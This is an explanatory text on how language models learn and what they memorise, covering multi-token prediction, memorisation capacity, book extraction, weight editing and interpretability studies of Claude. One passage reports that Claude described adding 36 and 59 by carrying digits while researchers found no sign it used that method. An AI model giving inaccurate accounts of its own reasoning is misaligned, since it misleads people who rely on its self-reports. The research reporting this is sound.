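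If next-token training doesn't teach a model to plan ahead, training it to predict later tokens as well should help. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict the second, third or fourth token ahead, and their losses are added to the usual one. At the centre of the star, the model would have to predict both 37 and 9 before being shown 37.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared next-token and multi-token training on small graphs with two correct routes and a decoy. On four-node routes, the next-token model was right 92% of the time and the multi-token model 88%, a difference within the variation between runs. On six-node routes, the next-token model was right 60% of the time and the multi-token model 85%. If the decoy also leaves from the start, as it seems to in the paper's example, picking a route at random would succeed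 about two thirds of the time. The next-token model may therefore not have learned any planning that helped it on the longer routes.

The researchers also looked for planning inside the models. They compressed the activations from the prompt into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes contained about the model's state at each later token. In sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level ten tokens ahead, but on the graphs it stayed high. For short routes, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, which might mean the model worked backwards. They also contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't choose as about the decoy, compared with only 1.45 times as much for long routes.

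Next-token training can therefore produce some foresight when the task needs it and the route is short. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference in planning between the two training methods. However, they measured which states vary together, not whether the model uses the information.

Multi-token prediction helps much less on ordinary text. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) reports that developers now use the method widely, including for DeepSeek-V3 and V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Teoh trained models with 1.2 billion weights on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model predicted only the next token, and another also predicted the three after it. A third used Teoh's variant, in which the extra layers mainly learn to match the model's own next-token probabilities.

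| | Next token only | Multi-token | Teoh's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight general tests | 56.75% | 56.80% | 57.31% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 47.69% | 48.60% | 49.66% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 24.80% | 23.20% | 25.00% |
| HumanEval, coding (best of 64 attempts) | 39.02% | 40.85% | 43.90% |

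The rise in perplexity from 10.57 to 10.89 is equivalent to an increase in loss of about 0.04 bits per token. Standard multi-token training therefore made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token, and it left average accuracy on general tests almost unchanged. The mathematics and coding scores come from models trained further on those subjects. Some of the differences are very small, such as eight questions out of 500 on MATH-500. Training was also slower, with about 21% fewer tokens processed per second.

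Speed gives developers another reason to accept these drawbacks. The extra layers can draft several tokens for the main model to check together, which made the standard multi-token model generate text about 1.7 times as fast. Widespread use of multi-token prediction is therefore weak evidence that it teaches foresight. Teoh's variant further complicates the idea that it does, because it did better by training the extra layers to match next-token predictions instead of the later tokens themselves.

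### Reasoning before each prediction

Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) changes training more drastically. The model reads part of a text, writes a chain of thought and then predicts what comes next. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes the successful chains more likely.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Because many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, it selected those for which a small model's predictions were uncertain. The 14-billion-weight model it trained had already learned to write chains of thought. Predicting the next token directly, this model was right on 41.6% of the easiest group of test tokens and 20.4% of the hardest. After reinforcement pre-training, with a chain of thought before each guess, it was right on 45.1%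 and 23.8%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

These gains suggest that a single pass had not used all the information that could help predict the next token. But the new model had also trained on similar problems, and it used far more computation, writing up to about 8,000 tokens for each guess. Training used eight guesses per predicted token. The model still got more than three quarters of the hardest tokens wrong. Nobody knows how many of those were predictable, since a writer often has several equally good ways to continue.

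Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics, and the model's score on a set of difficult problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, whereas the new method raised it to 56.3%. But the starting model had already learned to write long chains of thought in post-training. Competition solutions don't contain these, so training on such solutions may have taught the model to stop writing long chains of thought. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a base model learns from scratch.

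Rewarding a model only when its guess exactly matches the next word has a flaw that cross-entropy loss doesn't share. *BOW* (Shen, Xu et al., 2025) gives the example of Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and other medical staff. "Mary is a" could continue with "nurse" or "doctor". Suppose "nurse" is right 60% of the time and "doctor" 40%. A model that always guesses "nurse" earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that guesses in proportion to the true frequencies earns 0.52. The reward therefore encourages reasoning that supports a single answer, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

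Shen and colleagues tried a similar exact-match reward on about 45,000 passages of narrative prose, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models' scores fell on all ten reasoning tests. On MMLU-Pro, one dropped from 58.5% to 46.2% and the other from 50.5% to 38.6%. Shen and colleagues' own method, which rewards a description of the plausible next words, left scores roughly unchanged. They were testing their own version of a rival method, but the results are a reason to doubt that the gains on mathematics carry over to other text.

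### Shortcuts in ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a story as a natural counterpart to the star. Bob betrays his friend Alex, loses their fight and reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer had to plan this explanation before writing the betrayal. In training, a model is given the betrayal before it predicts the explanation, so it can learn to explain earlier events without learning to set them up. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them, but they did not test this.

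The story is only a loose match for the star. The star's prompt fully determines the first step, but the story's first page doesn't determine whether Bob will betray Alex, so even an ideal predictor would be uncertain. A solution that gives the answer before the working is a closer match. The question determines the answer, but the model has that answer in its context when it learns to predict the working, and might use it to fill in steps it couldn't have produced without it.

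Ordinary text also has helpful features that the star lacks. Textbooks often put the working before the answer, so a model can learn each step separately. Problems come in many lengths, so a model can learn two-step cases before longer ones. In the star, all the arms are the same length and the hardest step always comes first.

Measurements on real text provide only indirect evidence. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a small model on web pages and found that its next-token predictions were most closely related to its computations on the most recent tokens, though earlier parts of the text still contributed. This could mean that the model mostly doesn't plan, but it could equally mean that most words don't require planning. Teoh's gains may be small because web text contains few shortcuts of this kind, or because predicting three more tokens is not enough to remove them, since the explanation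 of a betrayal may come a hundred pages later.

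## How much language models memorise from text

In the path-star task, networks copied from the prompt instead of learning to search. A language model can also avoid learning a rule by storing training text in its weights. Whether storing the text is easier than learning the rule depends mainly on how much text the model can hold compared with how much it trains on.

### Measuring what a model has stored

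A model can produce a string from its training data without having stored it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text containing a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply could give that answer without having seen it. They therefore divide what a model contains about its training data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular examples.

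They separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the process:

memorised bits = max(0, log₂ p(x | trained model) − log₂ p(x | reference model))

If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 110, the 40-bit difference counts as unintended memorisation, because general knowledge of the language doesn't account for it. If the trained model needs 150 bits or more, it has memorised nothing about the passage. This measure requires a good reference model, since a weak one would make ordinary knowledge of English look like memorisation.

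Random strings avoid this problem because they contain no patterns to generalise from. Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The models memorised small sets of sequences completely. With larger sets, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

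### When the text outgrows the memory

Morris and colleagues then trained models on varying amounts of web text, again in pieces of 64 tokens, after carefully removing duplicates. At first, the models memorised more as the amount of text grew. As the text approached a model's capacity, the loss on unseen text got worse. Once the text contained more information than the model could hold, unintended memorisation fell and the loss on unseen text began to improve. Researchers call this pattern of worsening and then improving loss double descent.

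One theory they mention is that a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which makes it generalise. They call the change grokking, but they observed it by comparing separate models trained on different amounts of text, not as a late jump in accuracy during one training run. It is closer to the change at a critical dataset size, above which a general circuit becomes more efficient than a memorising one.

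Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training passages word for word. But they completed passages they had never seen at almost exactly the same rate, so Morris and colleagues attribute all of these completions to generalisation.

However, a network doesn't need to fill its memory to generalise. Some of the small networks that Song and Ye trained on modular division generalised with spare capacity. But for several primes, the smallest networks that learned the whole division table had slightly too few weights to memorise the half used for training, by the researchers' estimate of capacity.

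Their measurements also show that memorising slows down as it uses more of a network's capacity. According to the formula they fitted, memorising random answers that fill 5% of the capacity takes about 21 epochs, while filling half of it takes about 3,100. Memorisation can therefore be the quicker route when a network has plenty of spare capacity.

### Eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens

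Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each training token. If text takes about 3 bits a token to encode, as assumed earlier for the detective novel, the training text contains about 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times what the model could hold.

So the model can't have stored all of its training text, but it has plenty of room for selected parts. At 3 bits a token, 29 billion bits would hold about 9.6 billion tokens, or 96,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The model also uses its weights for grammar and everything else it has learned, so the true limit must be lower.

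The figure of 3.6 bits may not apply to large language models, because it comes from models with at most 20 million weights and Llama 3 8B has 400 times as many. The training also repeated data far more than pretraining does. A model trained on 36,000 random sequences saw each one about 57,000 times, whereas developers train a language model on most of its text about once. A pretrained language model might therefore never fill the capacity that such experiments measure.

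Other experiments give lower figures, such as Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a pretrained model. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per weight, which the paper treats as a lower bound. With other models, measured storage was zero on the largest datasets. Those adapters had begun to learn the general statistics of random tokens, but after 16,000 steps they still couldn't encode any training sequence in fewer than 704 bits. A low measurement can therefore result from too little training rather than limited capacity.

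Llama 3 8B is too small to store all the text it was trained on. At 32 bits per weight, it takes up about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits. Even if every bit held training text, that would be only 0.017 bits per training token. The estimate of how much text the model can store is much less certain than this upper limit.

### Facts that no rule predicts

A model with limited space should still memorise some things. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Vitaly Feldman, 2020) makes this argument about classifiers. Many kinds of example are so rare that the training data may contain only one of each. A classifier trained on a single picture of an unusual bird can't distinguish a rare species from an ordinary bird with the wrong label. If it ignores all such pictures, it will do badly on rare species, which together can make up a large part of new data. It therefore has to memorise the label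 of every such picture, including some labels that are wrong. This is called the long-tail argument, after the many categories that each contain very few examples.

The same reasoning applies to facts in text. Suppose one web page gives the birthplace of an obscure botanist, who was equally likely to have come from any of 1,000 villages. A model that hasn't stored this fact needs about 10 bits to encode the village's name, and no rule can reduce this. If the training text contains a million such facts and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a new collection of text, about 10,000 of them will appear. A model that stored none of them would need about 100,000 extra bits to encode the new text. A model can't store only the facts that will reappear, because nothing in the training text shows which ones they are.

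Storing rare facts complicates the contrast between memorising and understanding because it lowers the loss on fresh text as well as on the training text. Even the ideal predictor in Sutskever's argument would therefore store a great many of them. The calculation for phone numbers gave a different answer for a number that occurs once because it counted only the data already collected and penalised every stored bit.

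A real model may be too small to memorise every rare fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

Models seem to memorise unusual material most. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million weights on more English text than it could hold. It typically memorised the passages with the rarest words most heavily. The text included a few passages in other languages, and the model could complete one line of Japanese from a single token. The data contained no duplicates, so repetition doesn't explain this.

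### Text that models can recite

Repetition in pretraining data strongly affects how much a model memorises. Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues word for word. According to *Merlin* (2026), Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorisation rises log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Lee and colleagues found in the same year that removing duplicated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. In later research, near-duplicates had about 80% as much effect as exact copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also lists repetition among the clearest predictors of memorisation. Morris and colleagues found that larger models memorised more about individual passages from the same amount of text.

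Memorisation varies greatly between texts, which averages hide. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is high for an exact 50-token match, because it corresponds to encoding the passage in about 10 bits, whereas ordinary text at 3 bits a token would take 150.

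Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The researchers got it to generate a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from just the first few words. At 3 bits a token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up about a millionth of what 70 billion weights could hold at 3.6 bits each.

Exact matching misses copies with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues searched for likely continuations that differed from the original by only a few tokens in a 2026 follow-up, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 36% chance of producing it nearly word for word. The researchers could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly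 from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 2.57% when they included near copies.

The amount of text a model can recite can also overstate how much it has stored. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment on OLMo-2-1B, which could complete many documents from its training data word for word, especially software licences. The researchers chose 1,000 memorised sequences, removed every exact copy from the data and trained the model on the altered data. It could still complete a significant fraction of them. Software licences are often very similar, so a model can learn the wording of one from others. This explanation is much less plausible when a model can recite a whole novel.

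Next-token training need not make a model store text verbatim, either. The open Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, were trained with a loss that leaves out some tokens. Books were also inserted into their training data up to 128 times. According to *Apertus* (2025), neither model's continuations resembled the books any more than unrelated texts did. The test measured overlap in wording, so the models may still have stored what happens in the books.

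### A network against a lookup table

A model can also be compared directly with a lookup table, if both have to pay for their size. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, prove an upper limit on a model's expected loss:

expected loss ≤ training loss + penalty

The penalty grows roughly with √(C/m), where C is the compressed size of the model in bits and m is the number of tokens. A model that is small compared with its data can't have stored most of it, so a low training loss guarantees reasonably good predictions of new tokens. The guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts in the training data.

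For the lookup table, the researchers counted which token followed each short sequence of tokens. They compared it with versions of GPT-2 Small that could use equally few earlier tokens. These are the guaranteed upper limits on loss, in bits per token:

| Earlier tokens available | Lookup table | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |

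The table gives the better guarantee when the context is at most one token. With longer contexts, it needs so many entries that its size outweighs any improvement in its predictions, while the network continues to improve, reaching 7.6 bits with 1,024 tokens. Storing short sequences is therefore an inefficient way to predict text once the context is longer than a word or two. The network must be using patterns that many sequences share, though these could be patterns of grammar or topic.

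### What survives when researchers damage the memory

Another way to distinguish learned rules from memorised data is to damage a model and see which it loses first. Lotfi and colleagues generated 984 integer sequences with short programs, and made a second set by picking integers at random from those in the first. They trained a GPT-2 Small model from scratch on each set for 1,000 epochs, then quantised the models, rounding the weights to fewer and fewer possible values. Accuracy fell much sooner on the random sequences than on the rule-generated ones.

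Lack of space can't explain the difference. Even at 10 bits per integer, the random set contains only about 300,000 bits, while a model with 124 million weights could hold about 450 million at 3.6 bits per weight. The model trained on the rule-generated sequences had room to store them as a list, yet it evidently represented them in a way that survived rounding better. But the researchers measured accuracy on the training sequences, so this doesn't show that the model could continue new ones. They compare the result with an earlier finding by Jin and colleagues that shrinking language models harms factual recall before it harms learning from examples in the prompt.

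Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, damaged a real language model more selectively. Curvature means how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in some directions. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat in an average over many texts, while directions that many texts rely on stay curved. The researchers estimated this average from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest parts of the MLP weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

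The edit cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could recite word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which has to train on examples of the text to forget, left it at 60.0%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase in loss of about 0.26 bits per token.

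The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Type of task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare kinds of facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Common facts may depend on weights the model uses for many texts, and the edit was designed to keep those weights.

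A test on an image classifier shows that the method can remove memorised answers and leave a rule in place. The researchers had trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit cut its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on the same images from 10.5% to 66.5%. As in the addition models of *Reason to Rote*, memorising a wrong answer had not removed the model's ability to produce something close to the right one.

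### Why arithmetic suffered

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. If it depended on a general procedure, we might expect it to survive, as logic did. When asked for the total of 20, 80 and 160 sheep in a word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%.

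Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have memorised the arithmetic problems. Its capacity would allow this, because storing all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would take only about 60,000 bits. Alternatively, it may calculate the answers using directions in its weights that little else depends on. Most text contains no arithmetic, so these directions would look flat on average even if they carried out an exact procedure.

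The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B would fit the second explanation. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 affects very few tokens in ordinary text, so the edit could easily remove it. But the edit could also remove a precise mechanism, like the circles in networks trained on modular addition. It ranks weights by how widely the model uses them, so it would treat a rarely used procedure much like a stored answer. A better test would compare sums that appear in OLMo-2's public training data with sums that don't. If the model had mostly stored answers, it should have been much worse at the missing sums even before the edit.

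The survival of logical reasoning is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some of these tasks supply the rules in the prompt, and in the researchers' example the model writes out its steps. The researchers edited only three of the model's 32 layers, chosen because changing them suppressed recitation without doing too much other harm. Logical reasoning may depend more on other layers. Still, the model lost most of its ability to recite text but kept these reasoning abilities, which would be surprising if it solved such problems by reciting. The results offer some support for Karpathy's proposal to strip out knowledge and keep a cognitive core, though the edited model was bad at arithmetic.

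### What a full memory favours

Language models mostly store text word for word when it is distinctive and recurs, as famous novels and standard licences do. They also store facts that no rule predicts, as far as their capacity and training allow. Their weights can't hold most of the remaining text, so they have to rely on patterns that many passages share. Arithmetic could involve either memorised answers or shared patterns, since a small table of sums takes almost no capacity to store and a large one is far too big.

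Limited memory pushes a model to find shared patterns, but it doesn't favour reasoning in particular. Suppose a grammatical pattern saves 0.01 bits on every token. Over 15 trillion tokens, that saves 150 billion bits. If the same text contains 100 million subtractions and a general procedure saves 5 bits on each, it saves half a billion bits in total, 300 times less. These numbers are invented, but with a gap like this, a model with a full memory might improve its grammar long before it learns the general procedure for subtraction. It could also get much of the saving on subtraction from heuristics.

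In the experiments with web text, Morris and colleagues report that their models began to generalise as their memory filled up, meaning that the models' loss on new 64-token pieces of text fell. A model could achieve that through better spelling, grammar and guesses about the topic, so the result doesn't show that the models learned to reason.

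## What has been found inside large language models

To find out whether a language model computes intermediate results, researchers have to examine its activations while it processes text. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and can edit their activations as they run.

### Tracing a computation

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model, a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement model imitates the original but uses 30 million artificial neurons, called features, in place of the MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers label a feature by looking at the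 texts that activate it, so a feature that responds to mentions of Texas becomes a "Texas" feature.

For each prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer, then draw the strongest links as a graph. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they strengthen or weaken the same features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

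### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found a chain inside the model from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else.

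The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the middle step. It replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The hypothesis had predicted this specific wrong answer, much as one can predict that cancelling the borrow in 226 − 68 will give 168.

The representation of Texas therefore passes the first two tests for a reasoning-like representation, since it is present and affects the answer. Generalisation is harder to judge, because Claude's training data isn't public and may include similar sentences. But the swap is some evidence of it. Few texts can have put Dallas in California and then named Sacramento, so the model is unlikely to have memorised that answer. The second step evidently accepts different states as input. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though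 the researchers sometimes had to insert the new features more strongly.

Each step still depends on a stored fact, since the capital of Texas can't be derived from a rule. The reasoning is in combining the two facts, which a table of memorised sentences couldn't do.

Some representations also carry over between languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used many of the same features each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. A model that had only memorised separate strings in each language wouldn't respond this way.

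### How often the middle step appears

The Dallas example shows that a model can reason in this way, but not how often it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests more questions using a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations in a middle layer into a list of words. A simpler method treats the middle layer as if it were the last, but it often gives nonsense in earlier layers because the network represents information differently there.

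To correct for this, the researchers measured how a tiny change in one layer's activations, h, changes the final layer's activations at the same position and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text resembling pretraining data:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Multiplying a new activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer. Converting the estimate into token probabilities ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one context.

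When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list from its middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word on the list has its own direction in the activations. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

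They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the direction for "spider" doesn't simply contain some of the direction for "8", because then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

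The failed swaps are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the lens may have missed the middle step. The lens has one direction per token, so it can show "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also chose questions with a known middle step, so 70% is not an estimate of how often Claude reasons this way in ordinary use.

Longer chains can also fit into one pass. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The lens first ranks 21 at the top about 71% of the way through the network, then 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching activations confirmed that these depths matter for the calculation.

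If each step took 8% of the network's depth, the remaining layers would have room for only about three more steps after 21. This is a rough estimate from one easy example, and different steps may need different numbers of layers.

Models can also calculate silently while writing about something else, though less reliably. In one experiment, a model had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although neither number appeared in the text. The correct answer was among the lens's top five words in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only silent task, but in 72% when the model also had to concentrate on an unrelated concept.

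### Adding without carrying

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two routes in parallel. In one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate features for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the approximate sum with the last digit to get 95.

Combining an estimate with the last digit can produce exact answers without the method taught in school. Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. Only one of them, 95, ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 into the tens column, because the estimate already includes it. If the estimate had been 78 to 87, the same method would have given 85, which looks like a forgotten carry. The carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in much longer sums therefore don't prove that those models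 carry digits as people do.

Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama 3 8B, but they emphasise many small contributions that add up to the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe more of a sequence, in which features of the two numbers activate features of the sum. Both studies suggest that a model can be accurate by combining partial rules, none of which could solve the problem alone.

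Part of this method is memorised. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. But it applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, counting both orders, so it isn't a stored answer to a particular sum. The model combines it with an estimate to add pairs that it may never have seen. This is a procedure, although it may not work on numbers of every length.

The same feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. A citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* should give the year 1995, because the first volume appeared in 1960, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature passes the causal test, because the last digit changed to 8, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. The example also shows that arithmetic can help a model predict ordinary text,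 and that the model can reuse one piece of arithmetic in very different contexts.

A model must also avoid giving an intermediate result as its answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But features that detect a longer calculation help direct the 9 into the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what it does in a single pass.

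### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When completing a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to choose possible rhymes before it starts the second line, rather than looking for one at the end. It completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

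Changing the features at the line break changed the ending, but changing them at other positions had no such effect, so the intervention wasn't simply making the model more likely to say a particular word at any time. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them led to wording that suited "habit" instead.

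The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the inserted word, often by rewriting the whole line. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it had originally written about a peaceful night, but it wrote about a meadow when "green" was inserted.

The later study found the same effect in a different poem. Claude was going to end a line with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "the morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced the word before it.

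Training on next-token prediction could produce this kind of planning, even though it scores each token separately. At the line break, the model has to predict only the first word of the next line. But later positions can use attention to retrieve what the network computed there, so training also adjusts that computation to improve later predictions. A model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict a line that was written with the rhyme in mind.

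The causal evidence for the planned word is strong, and the inserted rhymes worked in a variety of poems. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the replacement model lacked features for the other planned words. Choosing one word a line ahead is also much easier than planning the solution to a detective novel.

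### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have a small set of representations that many parts of the network can use for different purposes. This is a broader claim than saying that models sometimes compute an intermediate step.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws on global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience. The paper explains that the brain controls posture and breathing without deliberate thought, while a person can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping. According to the theory, information becomes available for description and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar function in Claude, and took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

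Their candidate is the J-space, which consists of combinations of a few of the Jacobian lens's word directions. About 25 directions are active at a time, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether this small part matters, the researchers built representations, without using the lens, of the middle steps in 90 two-step questions. They then split each representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space and swapped each part separately.

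| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space (about 10–15% of the variation) | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with the middle step's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the part outside the J-space affects the answer mostly because later layers copy its information back into the J-space. A probe could find the middle step in either part, but the model's answer depends mainly on the smaller part, inside the J-space.

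A shared representation should also work with different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. Across four questions about countries, 42 of 48 such swaps succeeded. The method worked less well for months and animals, and none of the 48 swaps of number words succeeded at normal strength. Overall, 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

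When many questions can reuse an intermediate step, training should favour that step over memorising each answer separately, because it requires less storage. Suppose the training text contains ten kinds of question about the states in which 1,000 cities lie. A table of direct answers would need 10,000 entries. Storing each city's state and ten facts about each of 50 states would take only 1,500, plus a way to combine them. With only one kind of question, the direct table would need 1,000 entries and the two-step method 1,050.

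### What the workspace is needed for

Much of what a language model does doesn't seem to use the workspace. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had another representation of the language that was enough for writing it but not for answering questions about it.

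An experiment on line length gave a similar result. When Claude only had to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, number words were essentially absent from the lens, and changing numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When Claude had to report the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing values in the forties with values in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

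The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't just stop the model from saying those words. The most extensive version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgments and questions whose answers could be copied from a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

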